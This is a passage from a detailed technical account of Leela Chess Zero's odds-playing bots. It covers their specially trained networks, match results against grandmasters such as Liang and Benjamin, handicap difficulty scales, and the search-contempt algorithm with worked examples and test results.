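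Indirect evidence comes from the rook-odds bot, which the team gave a network trained specifically for rook odds in late November 2024. Replying to Blass (2024) in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Kaufman said the new network was not a lot stronger at rook odds than the knight-odds network had been, but should be far less willing to accept draws. He gave no numbers for the comparison, but his account suggests that most of what the knight-odds network had learned carries over to rook odds. Learning to expect human mistakes and general experience of playing from behind would carry over, but detailed knowledge of openings without a particular knight would not. The team later trained one network for both handicaps, and the bots still used it a year afterwards.

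### Results in public games

The network's first results on Lichess were much better than the old bot's. From its upgrade just before 28 September to 6 October, LeelaKnightOdds-dev won 164 games, drew five and lost none against people rated above 2400, in games with at least three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Most opponents were rated in the 2500s. Kaufman put the performance rating at nearly 3300, compared with about 3000 in blitz for the bot with an unchanged network early in the year.

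The difference of nearly 300 points is probably real but imprecise. With scores this high, two losses in place of two wins would have lowered the estimate by about 100 points. As with the old bot, few opponents were near the top level. Kaufman was willing to bet on the bot in a 3'+2" match against Magnus Carlsen, but said it was risky to extrapolate that far. He thought a player rated about 2700 FIDE might be able to beat it in rapid chess.

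Three grandmasters then tested the network in longer series, all before the team changed the search in late February 2025. The table compares their results with David Navara's games against the unchanged network. The performance ratings are based on the opponents' FIDE ratings.

| Opponent and rating | Network | Human's clock | Leela's score | Leela's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, 2688 | standard, with contempt | 3'+2" | 1½–4½ | about 2500 |
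| Lenderman, about 2500 | odds network | 15'+10" | 15–3 | about 2780 |
| Liang, 2687 | odds network | 3'+2" | 8–2 | about 2930 |
| Liang, 2687 | odds network | other speeds | 1½–2½ | about 2600 |
| Benjamin, 2473 (practice) | odds network in most games | 10'+3" | 69–8 | about 2850 |
| Benjamin, 2473 (match) | odds network | 60'+30" | 3½–4½ | about 2430 |

### Lenderman and Liang

Leela won 14, drew two and lost two of its 18 unofficial games against Alex Lenderman on Lichess, played at 15'+10". No grandmaster had ever lost an official knight-odds match at that speed, and Leela's performance rating was about 400 points higher than Komodo Dragon's had been in its three matches. A member of the Leela community later put the score at 19 wins, three draws and two losses, but said Lenderman had started playing too fast after the first ten games. Some of Leela's margin may therefore reflect tiredness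 or loss of interest, but 15–3 is a large margin even allowing for that.

The first official match for a retrained network was against Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster ranked 42nd in the world. Under the conditions in *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang* (Marcogio9, 2024), play would start on 12 December, with 10 minutes per game plus 5 seconds per move for Liang, and the players could change the speed after every pair of games. Leela would alternate between starting without its b1 knight and without its g1 knight, and the first side to win six games would win the match. Leela played at bullet speed.

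In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Kaufman (2024) expected a close match because an anonymous grandmaster had recently nearly equaled the bot's score in slower games. Blass looked up those games and found that the two had tied 4½–4½ at 15'+5".

Leela won the match with six wins, seven draws and one loss. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports six wins and four draws for Leela in the 3'+2" section. Liang won one and drew three of the other four games, which presumably included the opening ones at 10'+5". Leela's blitz result was more than 400 points better than the standard network's against Navara at the same speed, but the samples are only ten and six games, and Navara's thorough preparation probably made the standard network look worse. The earlier comparison, based on public games, puts the gain nearer 300.

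After the match, other top grandmasters played the bot, mostly at 3'+2", with similar results. The project concluded that even strong players now needed longer time controls to stay competitive.

### Benjamin at a classical time control

Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old three-time US champion, agreed to play eight games at 60'+30" on 25–27 January 2025. He had played Rybka and helped IBM prepare Deep Blue for its 1997 match with Garry Kasparov. According to Kaufman (2024), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, no engine had ever tried to give a grandmaster a knight at a time control slower than rapid. The original plan was 90'+30", but Benjamin thought the extra half-hour would make no difference. He believed that many moves win with an extra knight, and that the task is mostly to overlook nothing.

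Benjamin had prepared by playing hundreds of games against the odds bots. At 10'+3" he had one win, 14 draws and 62 losses against the knight bot, which used the retrained network in nearly all of these games. His only win, on 11 November, took 129 moves. Kaufman warned that time pressure had decided many of these games and that Benjamin would have about seven times as long to think in the match.

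Leela had White in every game and again alternated which knight it gave up. It searched 20,000 nodes per move and followed an opening book prepared by Kaufman. Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third. Kaufman then raised the limit to 30,000 nodes, reasoning that a grandmaster with an hour on the clock calculates further ahead than the fast players the bot had been tuned for. Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew four, the last of them from a losing endgame. Benjamin won the match 4½–3½.

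Benjamin's record measures the effect of the clock more directly than a comparison between different players. Leela performed about 370 rating points above him in practice and about 45 below him in the match. Some of the difference may come from how seriously he took the two sets of games, and eight match games are a small sample, but both results fit the view that extra time mainly helps the side with the extra piece. Leela scored evenly without its g1 knight and worse without its b1 knight, as Dragon had against Wirig.

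Jouni Uski, a forum member, complained that the human's clock made this a match at knight odds plus time odds of about a hundred to one. Kaufman replied that more time would have hurt Leela, but his own experience with a higher node limit makes that less certain. In the five days after he raised the limit to 30,000 nodes, the bot played nearly 1,700 games and lost only two, not counting three forfeited through crashes and reboots. It also beat Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, 8½–½ at 3'+2". Kaufman couldn't explain why 30,000 nodes seemed better against people when 15,000 had tested best against imitations of them.

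The test opponents may have been easier to trick than real people, which would make a shorter search look better than it is. Blass had warned of this kind of problem before the Navara match. The increase in the node limit is weak evidence for it, because the team kept improving the opening book during the same period and most of the later games were blitz, where the bot had already been winning nearly every game. Blass (2025) added in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that before the increase the bot had twice lost at 15'+10" to a player rated well below 2600 on Lichess, but that was too few games to settle the matter.

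Blass also argued that a search is wrong if searching more makes the engine evaluate positions as lost when it wins them in practice. He wrote that a correct search would assign probabilities to the opponent's moves and calculate the expected result. Kaufman agreed, but said nobody had yet found a better search for odds games. He thought the evaluations of a conventional engine such as Stockfish, with a network trained for odds, might be steadier as it searched deeper, though minimax would still assume that the opponent always plays the best reply. Soon afterwards, another forum member mentioned an experimental version of Lc0 with search-contempt, which limits how far the imagined opponent can improve its replies.

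## Networks for queen odds and for any missing pieces

In early November 2024, all four of the project's Lichess bots, including LeelaQueenOdds, ran on the network fine-tuned for knight odds. That network's training games had all started with a knight missing and the queen in place. On 13 November, a volunteer known as Noah released a network trained for queen odds, which LeelaQueenOdds used until late July 2025.

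### The published recipe

The project kept its knight-odds network private, but Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, confirmed that anyone could download the queen-odds network. Noah also published the configuration files, the script that generates the games, and the training data for versions 1 and 2 of the network.

Queen-odds networks are trained like other odds networks, with Leela missing its queen in every game. lucario6607 wrote in Kaufman's December 2025 discussion that a training set used to contain 100,000 games and now contains upwards of 400,000. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who warned of significant factual uncertainty, wrote that the opponents are the Maia networks and that, as far as they knew, Maia has no information about the clock. If so, a network that learned from Maia's mistakes treats a one-minute game and a fifteen-minute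 game alike.

Joshi, the inventor of search-contempt, recommends version 2 for queen-odds games in *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, published under the name amjshl. Joshi also supplies a modified copy of Noah's script for self-play experiments with an ordinary network. The same page lists the best search lengths under the standard search as around 20,000 nodes per move at knight odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 1,000 at queen odds. The best length falls as the handicap grows because a larger handicap makes the game even against a weaker player, who overlooks more.

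Running the script with a second copy of Leela instead of the human-like opponent would also test the effect of familiarity alone, a test that is missing for knight odds.

### Level with a queen missing

Noah warns that the network is unlikely to work as intended for analysing normal positions or playing normal chess, because it evaluates the queen-odds starting position as completely equal. A standard Leela network would rate the same position as almost certainly lost for White.

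The new rating makes sense if the human-like opponent was weak enough for Leela to score about half the points without a queen. Kaufman says the odds bots assume an opponent strong enough to score 50 per cent at the given odds. This is why they often allow an early repetition when the opening has gone well for the human. The network then estimates Leela's expected score at slightly below 50 per cent, so a draw is an improvement.

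Retraining moves the zero point of the evaluation by a whole queen, which makes the search more sensitive in the positions where odds games take place. Suppose, for illustration, that a queen is worth 630 rating points and a slip loses the equivalent of 50. In a level position, the slip lowers the expected score from 0.50 to 0.43. For a side already 630 points ahead, it lowers the expected score from 0.974 to 0.966, about a ninth as much. Differences shrink in the same way for the side that is behind, so a standard network playing without a queen rates nearly every move as hopeless, with only tiny differences between them. The number of nodes the search needs to overrule the policy grows with the inverse square of that difference, so a gap a ninth as large takes roughly 70 times as many nodes. The retrained network is most sensitive at queen odds and less so in ordinary chess, where it should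 rate the starting position as all but won for White.

Subtracting a constant from the evaluation wouldn't make the network suitable for ordinary chess again. Its policy would still predict human errors as Black's most likely replies and steer White toward the complications that a player without a queen needs, which are often a poor choice from an equal start. Noah warned of a loss of strength but didn't quantify it. The loss matters little to the project in practice, because fine-tuning leaves the original network's file unchanged, and Lc0 can load whichever network suits the game.

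### Replacing Noah's network

A network by naca fox and lucario6607, also trained for queen odds, replaced Noah's on about 26 July 2025. Kaufman wrote at the time that it was not yet clear the new network was stronger, but that on balance it seemed a bit stronger against both human-like bots and people (quoted in Restrepo, 2025). In its first four games at 3'+0", the new network beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest 3–1. Ehlvest had played Rybka at pawn odds eighteen years earlier.

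In early December 2025, the team replaced it with a network that started from BT4, a larger standard network than the T3 used before. Kaufman reported a gain of about 50 Elo against bots and thought early results against people showed a similar or larger gain. A forum member with about 1,400 games against the bot and a win rate near 20 per cent had not noticed any difference. By the Elo formula, a 50-point gain would lower a 20 per cent score to about 16 per cent, a change that a player could easily miss.

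### A bot for almost any missing pieces

Most people who played the bots chose the hardest, LeelaKnightOdds, or the easiest, LeelaQueenOdds. In less than a year, LeelaKnightOdds had accumulated 60 days of playing time and LeelaQueenOdds 100, against 40 for the rook and queen-for-knight bots together. The Leela Chess Zero project thought the two middle bots filled the gap poorly, partly because queen odds and queen-for-knight odds were more than 400 Elo apart. Many people could not beat Leela even with an extra queen, especially in fast games.

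The project's answer was LeelaPieceOdds, which was online by 29 November 2024. It accepted 21 starting positions with Leela as White and the matching 21 with Leela as Black, ranging from a missing knight to a missing queen and two rooks. The team excluded some traditional handicaps and restricted others:

- It removes no pawns and gives no extra moves. Both change the openings, and removing pawns can help Leela develop its pieces faster, which undoes part of the handicap.
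- It removes both bishops or neither, because the weak squares left by a single missing bishop distort the game long after the opening.
- If a single rook goes, it is the one on the queen's side, so Leela can still castle on the king's side.

The bot doesn't use contempt, since an odds network's estimates already allow for human mistakes. The Leela Chess Zero project found that such a network also played better at large handicaps, particularly when more than one piece was missing.

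Kaufman (2024) explains in *LeelaPieceOdds* that the bot used the queen-odds network for the unusual handicaps because no network yet existed for them. The announcement credits a "dedicated piece odds network", which could wrongly suggest one trained for all these positions. When Leela gave two knights, for example, it started with a queen, which the network had never had at the start of a training game. Kaufman still thought it played these handicaps far better than any other engine or person could. An anonymous grandmaster had already lost a 5'+3" game to it with two extra knights, which Kaufman said would have seemed unimaginable a year earlier.

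Kaufman also compared the queen-for-knight bot with the best human record he knew. Nakamura had reached a blitz rating of 2300 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for at least a knight or bishop in games at 3'+0". Kaufman put the bot at about 3200 on the same scale, 900 points higher. His figure is rough because he converted a result at 5'+3" to a faster clock and then from Lichess ratings to Chess.com ones. A LessWrong reader remembered Nakamura's rating as 2500, which would cut the lead to 700.

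### Playing Black with a network trained for White

If Leela plays Black without a queen and the human opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, the SwapColors option makes Lc0 give the network a mirrored board. On that board, White has no queen, Black's king's pawn has advanced two squares, and it is White's turn. The rules of chess are the same for both sides, so the network's estimates apply to the real position once Lc0 has swapped the colours back. The mirrored position is still unusual for the network, because Black has already moved and White hasn't, while White moved first in every training game.

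Black gives up the first move as well as the pieces. Leela Chess Zero estimated that the difference between the colours is about 100 Elo, which is more than in ordinary chess, though other estimates differ.

| Source of the figure | Handicap | White's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ratings for the bot with an unchanged network, early 2024 | rook | 150 |
| Reference ratings on the queen-odds leaderboard, November 2024 | queen | 50 |
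| Leela Chess Zero's estimate for LeelaPieceOdds | all | about 100 |
| Survey of games at 3'+2", March and April 2025 | queen | 160 |

The leaderboard's gap is exactly 50 points at every time control, so it is probably an assumption. The survey found that a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black. When a player complained that the bot was sometimes much weaker than usual, Kaufman said the colour of the training games was a major issue. The mirrored positions may contribute, but the expected gap for the rook bot was already 150 points before any odds training, so the lost first move probably accounts for most of the gap.

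### The difficulty scale

To rank the handicaps, Leela Chess Zero published approximate values of 9.0 for a queen, 4.6 for a rook, 7.0 for the pair of bishops and 3.0 for a knight. Each point is worth roughly 70 Elo. The announcement lists the positions in order of these values.

The scale gives only differences in difficulty, so a prediction needs one handicap with a known strength. The queen-odds leaderboard provides one by rating the bot separately for each combination of speed and colour. In the list that Blass copied in mid-November 2024 into the discussion where Kaufman was reporting results, the bot's reference rating with White was 2612 at 1'+0", 2350 at 3'+2", 2291 at 5'+3" and 2155 at 15'+10".

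When Leela plays White at 5'+3" without its queen and a rook, it is missing 9.0 + 4.6 = 13.6 points of material, 4.6 more than at queen odds. At 70 Elo per point, this lowers the human's break-even rating by 322 Elo, from 2291 at queen odds to about 1970. If Leela has Black, the break-even rating is about 1870. The table applies the same calculation to other handicaps with Leela as White. It also gives Kaufman's later values, from December 2025, which count White's or Black's f-pawn as 1 point, a knight as 3.0, a bishop as 3.5, a rook as 4.0 and a queen as 8.0.

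| Leela starts without | Project's scale | Kaufman's values | Predicted break-even at 5'+3", project's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2710 |
| Rook | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2600 |
| Two knights | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2500 |
| Two bishops | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2430 |
| Rook and knight | 7.6 | 7.0 | 2390 |
| Queen | 9.0 | 8.0 | 2290 |
| Two rooks | 9.2 | 8.0 | 2280 |
| Queen and rook | 13.6 | 12.0 | 1970 |
| Queen and two rooks | 18.2 | 16.0 | 1650 |

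The prediction for the largest handicap is plausible, because Kaufman wrote at the launch that players below 1500 might need an extra queen and two rooks to win, depending on the clock. But the starting figure is uncertain. Three days after Blass posted the list, Kaufman put the queen-odds bot close to 2500 at 3'+2", which is 150 points above the leaderboard figure, a difference equivalent to two points of material.

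The scale's rate of 70 Elo per point is much too low at small handicaps. The knight-odds bot had performed at nearly 3300 that autumn, hundreds of points above the prediction. The announcement puts queen odds and queen-for-knight odds more than 400 Elo apart, but its scale counts queen-for-knight odds as 9.0 − 3.0 = 6.0 points, which makes the gap only 210. A single rate cannot fit the whole range if, according to Kaufman's older rule of thumb, extra material is worth more rating points between strong players than between weak ones.

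Kaufman's piece values differ from the project's mainly in the rook. He argues that the usual values of 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen describe endgames, and that rook odds are closer to knight odds than to two-knight odds. He estimates that a fair match in slow games would need an opponent rated about 2600 FIDE at knight odds, 2400 at rook odds and perhaps 2000 at two-knight odds. That is 200 Elo per point throughout with his values, but with the project's values it would be 125 between the first two and about 290 between the last two. The steady rate with his values is partly expected, because he derived them from experience with the same bots. His rate is nearly three times the project's, which makes sense for slow games between strong players, who have the time and skill to use the extra material.

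Public games are only a rough check on either scale. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* estimated the bot's rating at each handicap by fitting a curve to its results against players of different strengths. Too few strong opponents played at the smaller handicaps, so the ratings there were extrapolated, and the estimate for two knights in blitz was visibly off. At the largest handicap, a single user had played more than a thousand games. The writer also won somewhat more often than the data predicted for a player with the same rating, and guessed that the ratings were inflated by a couple of hundred points.

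### Which network for which handicap

In July 2025 the team replaced the queen-odds network in LeelaPieceOdds for most handicaps in which Leela keeps its queen. The new network, by lucario6607 and naca fox, was trained on rook-odds games. Kaufman (2025), in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, reports that it was no better than the existing network at rook odds, but that when Leela gave up two or three pieces, it was about 100 Elo stronger than the queen-odds network in games against bots that simulate people. It won 19 and drew three of its first 22 games without two minor pieces (knights or bishops) against humans rated around 2400 or higher on Lichess.

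The team then tried the same network in LeelaQueenOdds, because it had scored well there against engines. People who had never beaten the bot began to win, and within days the team put the old network back. Restrepo, who had played some 9,000 games against the bot, had just celebrated his second win at 1'+0" when Kaufman told him he had been playing the experimental version.

Kaufman couldn't explain why a network that did well against bots, and was beating people easily at two-knight odds, failed against people at queen odds. The forum member with 1,400 games reported that the experimental version readily traded pieces, while the older one avoided trades whenever it could. A network that learned from rook-odds games usually had a queen to attack with, so it may never have learned how much a side without one depends on keeping its other pieces. A person who is a queen ahead can also win by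 trading everything, as titotal did against Stockfish. A network that predicts typical human moves may not follow that plan, which would explain why the tests missed the weakness.

The amount of missing material is therefore a poor predictor of how well a network will adapt. Two rooks are worth about as much as a queen on both scales, but the rook-odds network was an improvement when Leela gave two rooks and a failure when it gave a queen. It helped for most of the handicaps that left the queen on the board, even though its training had covered none of them. The team kept the queen-odds network for the handicap of all four minor pieces, which leaves Leela only its queen and rooks.

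The team has since added a network for two-knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) credits it with results almost as good as the queen-for-knight bot's, even though the two-knight handicap is slightly larger. The two handicaps are equal on the project's scale, but two knights is a point larger by Kaufman's values.

| Handicap | Network at the end of 2024 | Later networks |
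|---|---|---|
| Knight | marcus98's knight-odds network | marcus98's combined network for knight, bishop and rook odds |
| Rook | a rook-odds network | the same combined network |
| Queen | Noah's | naca fox and lucario6607's (July 2025), then one based on BT4 (December 2025) |
| Two knights | Noah's | the rook-odds network (July 2025), then naca fox's two-knight network |
| Queen for knight | the knight-odds network, at least in early November | a rook-odds network by naca fox (by March 2026) |
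| Four minor pieces | Noah's | still a queen-odds network after the July 2025 upgrade |

The combined network also plays knight odds in chess960. Two other volunteers trained networks for the bots, but by December 2025 neither had improved on those in use. Kaufman described progress on rook-odds networks as flat by then, while search changes were still bringing large gains.

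## Search-contempt: an imagined opponent that stops improving

The retrained networks had learned what people tend to play, but with the standard search their odds play got worse beyond a certain number of nodes. The bots therefore ran with a capped search, which at queen odds was about 800 nodes per move, according to Joshi. At the speed of the first knight-odds bot, 800 nodes take about a thirtieth of a second, so most of the hardware's power went unused.

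A Leela Discord message from 2024, copied into the TalkChess thread *Is it fair to say Lc0's search is based on the assumption*, says the engine prefers moves that win more often when the opponent replies weakly. As in the earlier example of the trap and the queen trade, this preference lasts only until PUCT has moved most of its visits on the opponent's turns to the refutation. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* wrote that past roughly 1,000 nodes the bot "would refute its best ideas".

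Ameya Joshi, an independent researcher, found a way round this by changing only how the search treats the opponent's turns. The paper describing the method appeared in April 2025, but Kaufman (2025) had already announced on 27 February, in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, that all four standard bots were using it.

### The algorithm

Search-contempt adds one number to the standard search, the search-contempt node limit, which Joshi writes as $N_{scl}$. The only thing that changes is how the search chooses moves on its way down the tree:

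1. Where the engine is to move, it picks a move by PUCT, however many visits the position has had.
2. Where the opponent is to move, it also uses PUCT until that position has had $N_{scl}$ visits.
3. At that moment it stores the number of visits each reply has received.
4. On every later visit to that position, it draws a reply at random in proportion to the stored numbers.

If $N_{scl}(s,a)$ is the stored count for reply a in position s, the chance of drawing that reply is

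$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{N_{scl}(s,a)}{N_{scl}}$$

and it stays the same however good or bad the reply later proves to be. Each of the opponent's positions has its own count. A reply near the top of the tree may reach the limit within a few hundred nodes, while positions further down may never reach it and so stay under PUCT throughout.

Joshi calls the second stage Thompson sampling, though that name usually refers to a method that keeps updating its probabilities as results come in, and here they never change. The method fixes them so that the average at the opponent's positions estimates $V_{response}$, the value of a position against an opponent who plays each reply with a known probability. Uri Blass had asked for this kind of search in January, and it works without a separate model of the opponent.

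With an infinite limit, the search is ordinary PUCT, and the code's default of a billion has the same effect. With a limit of 1, the imagined opponent always plays the reply with the highest policy probability. Between these extremes, amjshl describes the limit as the number of nodes the odds receiver searches, so the limit should be higher against a stronger opponent. The page's suggested limit is 28 for queen odds with the second version of Noah's network.

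### A trap with 28 visits

Suppose the odds giver has a quiet move worth 0.15 points and a trap that leaves a bishop where Black can take it. Black has three sensible replies to the trap, and the odds network's policy gives 0.50 to taking the bishop, 0.30 to castling and 0.20 to a queen move that refutes the trap. The refutation is several moves deep, so at first the three replies look about equally good. PUCT spreads its visits roughly in line with the policy, and after 28 visits the replies have received 15, 8 and 5 visits.

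From here on, the search goes deeper and its evaluations of the replies become accurate. The table follows the position up to 840 visits. The exploration constant is Lc0's default, and all the other numbers are invented.

| Black's reply | First 28 visits | Odds giver's score after it | 840 visits, standard search | 840 visits, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the bishop | 15 | 0.85 | 15 | 450 |
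| Castles | 8 | 0.35 | 22 | 240 |
| Refutation | 5 | 0.02 | 803 | 150 |
| Average score of the trap | | | 0.04 | 0.56 |

The search-contempt counts are averages, since the search draws its replies at random. Under the standard search, the trap would get fewer than 840 visits, because about 90 visits to the refutation pull the trap's average value below 0.15, and PUCT then selects the quiet move instead. Under search-contempt the trap keeps its value of 0.56, because Black still plays the queen move only 18 per cent of the time.

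On the day of the upgrade, a forum member asked Kaufman what the engine was doing less of if it now searched more deeply. He replied that limiting the opponent's nodes let it extend the search of its own possibilities. The table shows this shift, with no reduction in the total number of nodes. The standard search uses 803 of its 840 visits on the line that begins with the refutation, where White is lost anyway. Search-contempt uses 690 of its 840 on the positions that a fallible opponent is likely to reach, so it has far more nodes to find the strongest way to punish the mistake.

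Search-contempt does not help with every trap. If the network evaluates the queen move as winning for Black on the first visit, most of the 28 visits go to that move before the counts freeze, and the frozen opponent plays it nearly every time. The method favours traps whose refutation takes more than $N_{scl}$ visits to find. It steers the search toward positions that the network is, in Joshi's words, "bad at evaluating or searching". For the same reason, freezing the counts does little for an ordinary Leela network whose policy already favours the refutation.

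Search-contempt therefore accounts for human errors inside the search tree, whereas WDL contempt and the odds networks' evaluation account for errors beyond it. It also takes effect with far less search than WDL contempt, and in Joshi's test it already helped at 100 nodes.

### The queen-odds test

Joshi had both versions of the search give queen odds to the same fixed opponent. The last column gives the difference in rating points, treating the win percentages as expected scores.

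| Nodes per move | Standard search | Search-contempt | Difference in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% | about 110 |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% | about 160 |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% | about 450 |

Search-contempt keeps getting stronger at the search length where the standard search gets weaker. The two need about the same computation at equal node counts, so the gains in the first two rows require no extra computation. Most of the gain in the third row comes from a long search that was previously useless at queen odds.

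The paper doesn't report the number of games, any error bars, the value of $N_{scl}$, the identity of the opponent or whether a draw counts as half a win. If each figure came from 100 games, the standard search's fall of ten points between 800 and 20,000 nodes could be chance, but the 56-point gap in the last row could not. Kaufman's separate tests at knight odds make it more likely that the fall is real, because the best setting against imitation grandmasters was also a moderate one.

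The result may not fully apply to people, because the opponent was a fixed engine. Such an engine makes the same kinds of mistakes every time, and if it resembles the frozen opponent in the search, the searching engine in effect has a nearly perfect model of it, which nobody has of a human. The paper also doesn't name the network, which was presumably trained for queen odds, or include a run with an ordinary network, which would have shown how much of the gain the original Leela could have got from the search alone.

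### The gain against people

Joshi claims that the bots gained about 150 Elo against humans online. An earlier draft of the paper, which Joshi posted with the code, gives a range of 100–200, and neither version explains the calculation. On the night of the upgrade, Kaufman reported a substantial improvement against bots at all four handicaps, but said it was not yet clear how much the change would help against people.

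The ratings already given for LeelaQueenOdds at 3'+2" make a 150-point improvement from the search believable. Averaged over the two colours, the break-even rating in the survey of March and April 2025 is about 190 points higher than Kaufman's figure from the previous November, and about 270 higher for White alone. This is only a rough check, because Kaufman's figure was an estimate and the team was also working on the opening book.

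A change in the people playing could also have raised the figure. LeelaQueenOdds went from fewer than 10,000 games to more than 270,000 in the few months leading up to April 2025, so the survey covers many newcomers. People improve against the bot with practice. A grandmaster known on Lichess as Mikulas lost his first five blitz games at queen odds, pulled ahead after hundreds more, and then scored nearly even at a faster speed. Newcomers without that practice would make any version of the bot look stronger.

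*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* lists other suspected biases in the public games. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while those who lose keep playing because they find losing interesting. Players also tend to copy Leela's speed, and a commenter thought they resigned early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. These habits should have inflated the ratings of both the old and new searches, so they distort the bot's absolute rating more than the difference between the two.

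If more nodes help now, faster hardware should make the bots stronger. In June 2025 the team moved the rook and knight bots to a newer graphics card, which let them search 50 per cent more nodes in about the same time. Kaufman thought they seemed to be doing even better. But the knight bot had also seemed to improve after a similar increase in January, under the old search, so the June observation is weak evidence about search-contempt.

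### Cheaper training as a proposal

The paper's title refers to the computation needed to train an engine like AlphaZero. Self-play games need variety, which AlphaZero got by sometimes choosing a weaker move at random, lowering the quality of play. Joshi proposes a low search-contempt limit instead. When both sides assume a weak opponent, they seek complicated positions, and fewer games end in draws. In ordinary chess with 1,000 nodes per move, a limit of 5 gave roughly as many decisive games as draws.

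A 100-game match compared the two ways of adding variety, using settings that produced the same share of draws in self-play. Search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17, a lead of 70 Elo, with a 95 per cent interval of about 20 to 120 by the usual calculation. Its games are therefore probably of better quality, but Joshi didn't train a network on them to test whether it would learn faster. He suggests that a few hundred thousand games might be enough to train a network from scratch, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, and cites the odds networks, which needed only about 200,000. But those networks were already strong before the odds training began, so they are weak evidence for this.

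### Blunders and the choice of limit

One game from these experiments shows the risk of a low limit. In a roughly level position, the standard search would have chosen a normal rook move, but with a limit of 5 the engine pushed a pawn. The network rated the resulting position as almost exactly level on the scale from −1 to +1, when its true value for White was −0.82, close to lost. Five visits were too few for the imagined opponent to find the problem with the move, and the real opponent had 1,000 nodes to find it.

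Players of the odds bots saw something similar. In April 2025 a member of the TalkChess forum complained that LeelaQueenOdds occasionally made one-move blunders, sometimes right out of the opening, and suspected overloaded hardware. Kaufman replied in Restrepo's thread that the likely cause was the limit. The live bot's limit was 40, the estimated level of a "fair" opponent at queen odds. He wrote that to win without a queen, the engine "has to assume a rather low level of play".

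The arithmetic of the algorithm suggests two ways for this to happen. First, a gamble can fail. In the bishop example, 18 per cent of opponents find the refutation, and against them the trap looks like a blunder. Second, the search can miss a reply. A reply with no visits when the counts freeze has a probability of zero for the rest of the search, however many more nodes the engine searches. With Lc0's default settings, and if the replies look equally good, one with a policy below roughly 5 per cent gets none of the first 40 visits. The engine can then play a move that allows this reply without ever having examined it. The longer search that the method makes possible can't correct this kind of mistake.

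A higher limit closes the gap, but it also makes the imagined opponent better at finding refutations, which the limit was meant to prevent. The best value depends on the network as well as the handicap. Forty visits produce a stronger opponent when a stronger network guides them, so the limit needs retuning whenever the network changes. According to Leela Chess Zero, the search-contempt settings were still unfinished in December 2025, when the team was about to give LeelaQueenOdds its larger network.

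Blass (2025), in *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, asked whether the bots adapt to the time control. He guessed that people who break even with LeelaQueenOdds at one minute plus one second per move make more one-move blunders, while those who break even at ten minutes plus ten seconds make more positional mistakes. A forum member replied by quoting a comment that Kaufman had apparently left on YouTube. According to the comment, the bot ignores the clock and the opponent's rating and assumes one opponent strength for each handicap, which at queen odds might correspond to a grandmaster in bullet, an international master in blitz or a FIDE Master in rapid.

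Kaufman wrote in the same thread that the team could in theory train a separate network for every time control, but that the benefit would not justify the work. The limit is much easier to change than a network, and the algorithm would let the operators set it to 28 for a bullet game and 100 for a rapid one. But according to the YouTube comment, it wasn't clear that adapting would help much without knowing the remaining time, the increment and the opponent's true rating. There may be another obstacle, if Blass's guess is right. An opponent that looks at only 40 positions overlooks tactics, much as a person in a hurry does. A person with ten minutes may see the tactics but choose the wrong plan, and raising the limit would not make the imagined opponent err in that way.

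### Later versions

In August 2025, Joshi proposed a change aimed partly at the blunders. The pull request to the main Lc0 project (amjshl, 2025) moved search-contempt to the current version of the engine and added a setting called ScTemperature, which reshapes the frozen counts before the search draws from them. If it works like the temperature in self-play training, a value of 2 means taking the square root of each count. The 15, 8 and 5 visits of the example would then give the refutation a 25 per cent chance, up from 18, and the trap would be worth 0.48, so the engine would take fewer risks on traps of marginal value. Joshi writes only that the setting "might mitigate" some of the blunders, and recommends leaving it at 1, which changes nothing. The request also introduced lucario6607's idea of negative search-contempt, which presumably lets the engine assume a stronger opponent, by analogy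 with the older contempt setting. The developers had not merged the request by November 2025.

Kaufman credits lucario6607 with the bots' "variable search contempt", an improvement on Joshi's version, and a volunteer called Borg with making their total number of nodes variable, which Kaufman had suggested. He gives no formula for either. In the same discussion lucario6607 describes a recent change, perhaps variable search contempt itself, which splits the visits to the opponent's positions into two groups. Some continue under PUCT, as a regular search that catches most of the blunders a low limit would cause. The rest are drawn from the frozen counts as before, and their share grows as the search gets longer.

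In the example, nearly all the PUCT visits would go to the refutation, worth 0.02, while the visits sampled from the frozen counts would average 0.56. If PUCT had a quarter of the visits, the trap would be worth about 0.42, still well above the quiet move's 0.15. It would fall behind only if PUCT had more than three quarters of them. The mixture also helps when a refutation had no visits at the time the counts froze, because PUCT will eventually try it and its bad result will lower the move's average.

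lucario6607 also reports a remaining fault. The search "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks. The explanation may lie in the safeguard, since every PUCT visit that finds the refutation lowers the same average that the drawn visits are trying to hold up. Where a trap is only slightly better than the quiet move, a modest share is enough to reverse the order. In Joshi's queen-odds test, which used the simple version, the results were still improving at 20,000 nodes. On this reading the fault is a price the team paid for fewer blunders. But lucario6607 doesn't say how much search it takes for the tricks to disappear, and ended the account by asking another forum member to correct it.

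### Earlier searches that modelled the opponent

The idea of searching against a fallible opponent is much older than Leela. In 1993, David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch in Haifa, and Hiroyuki Iida with colleagues in Maastricht, independently developed what became known as opponent-model search. The engine has two evaluation functions, its own and a guess at the opponent's. On the opponent's turn it assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that looks best by the opponent's function, and then values that reply by its own:

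$$V_{OM}(s) = V(s_{r^*}) \qquad r^* = \arg\min_r V_{opp}(s_r)$$

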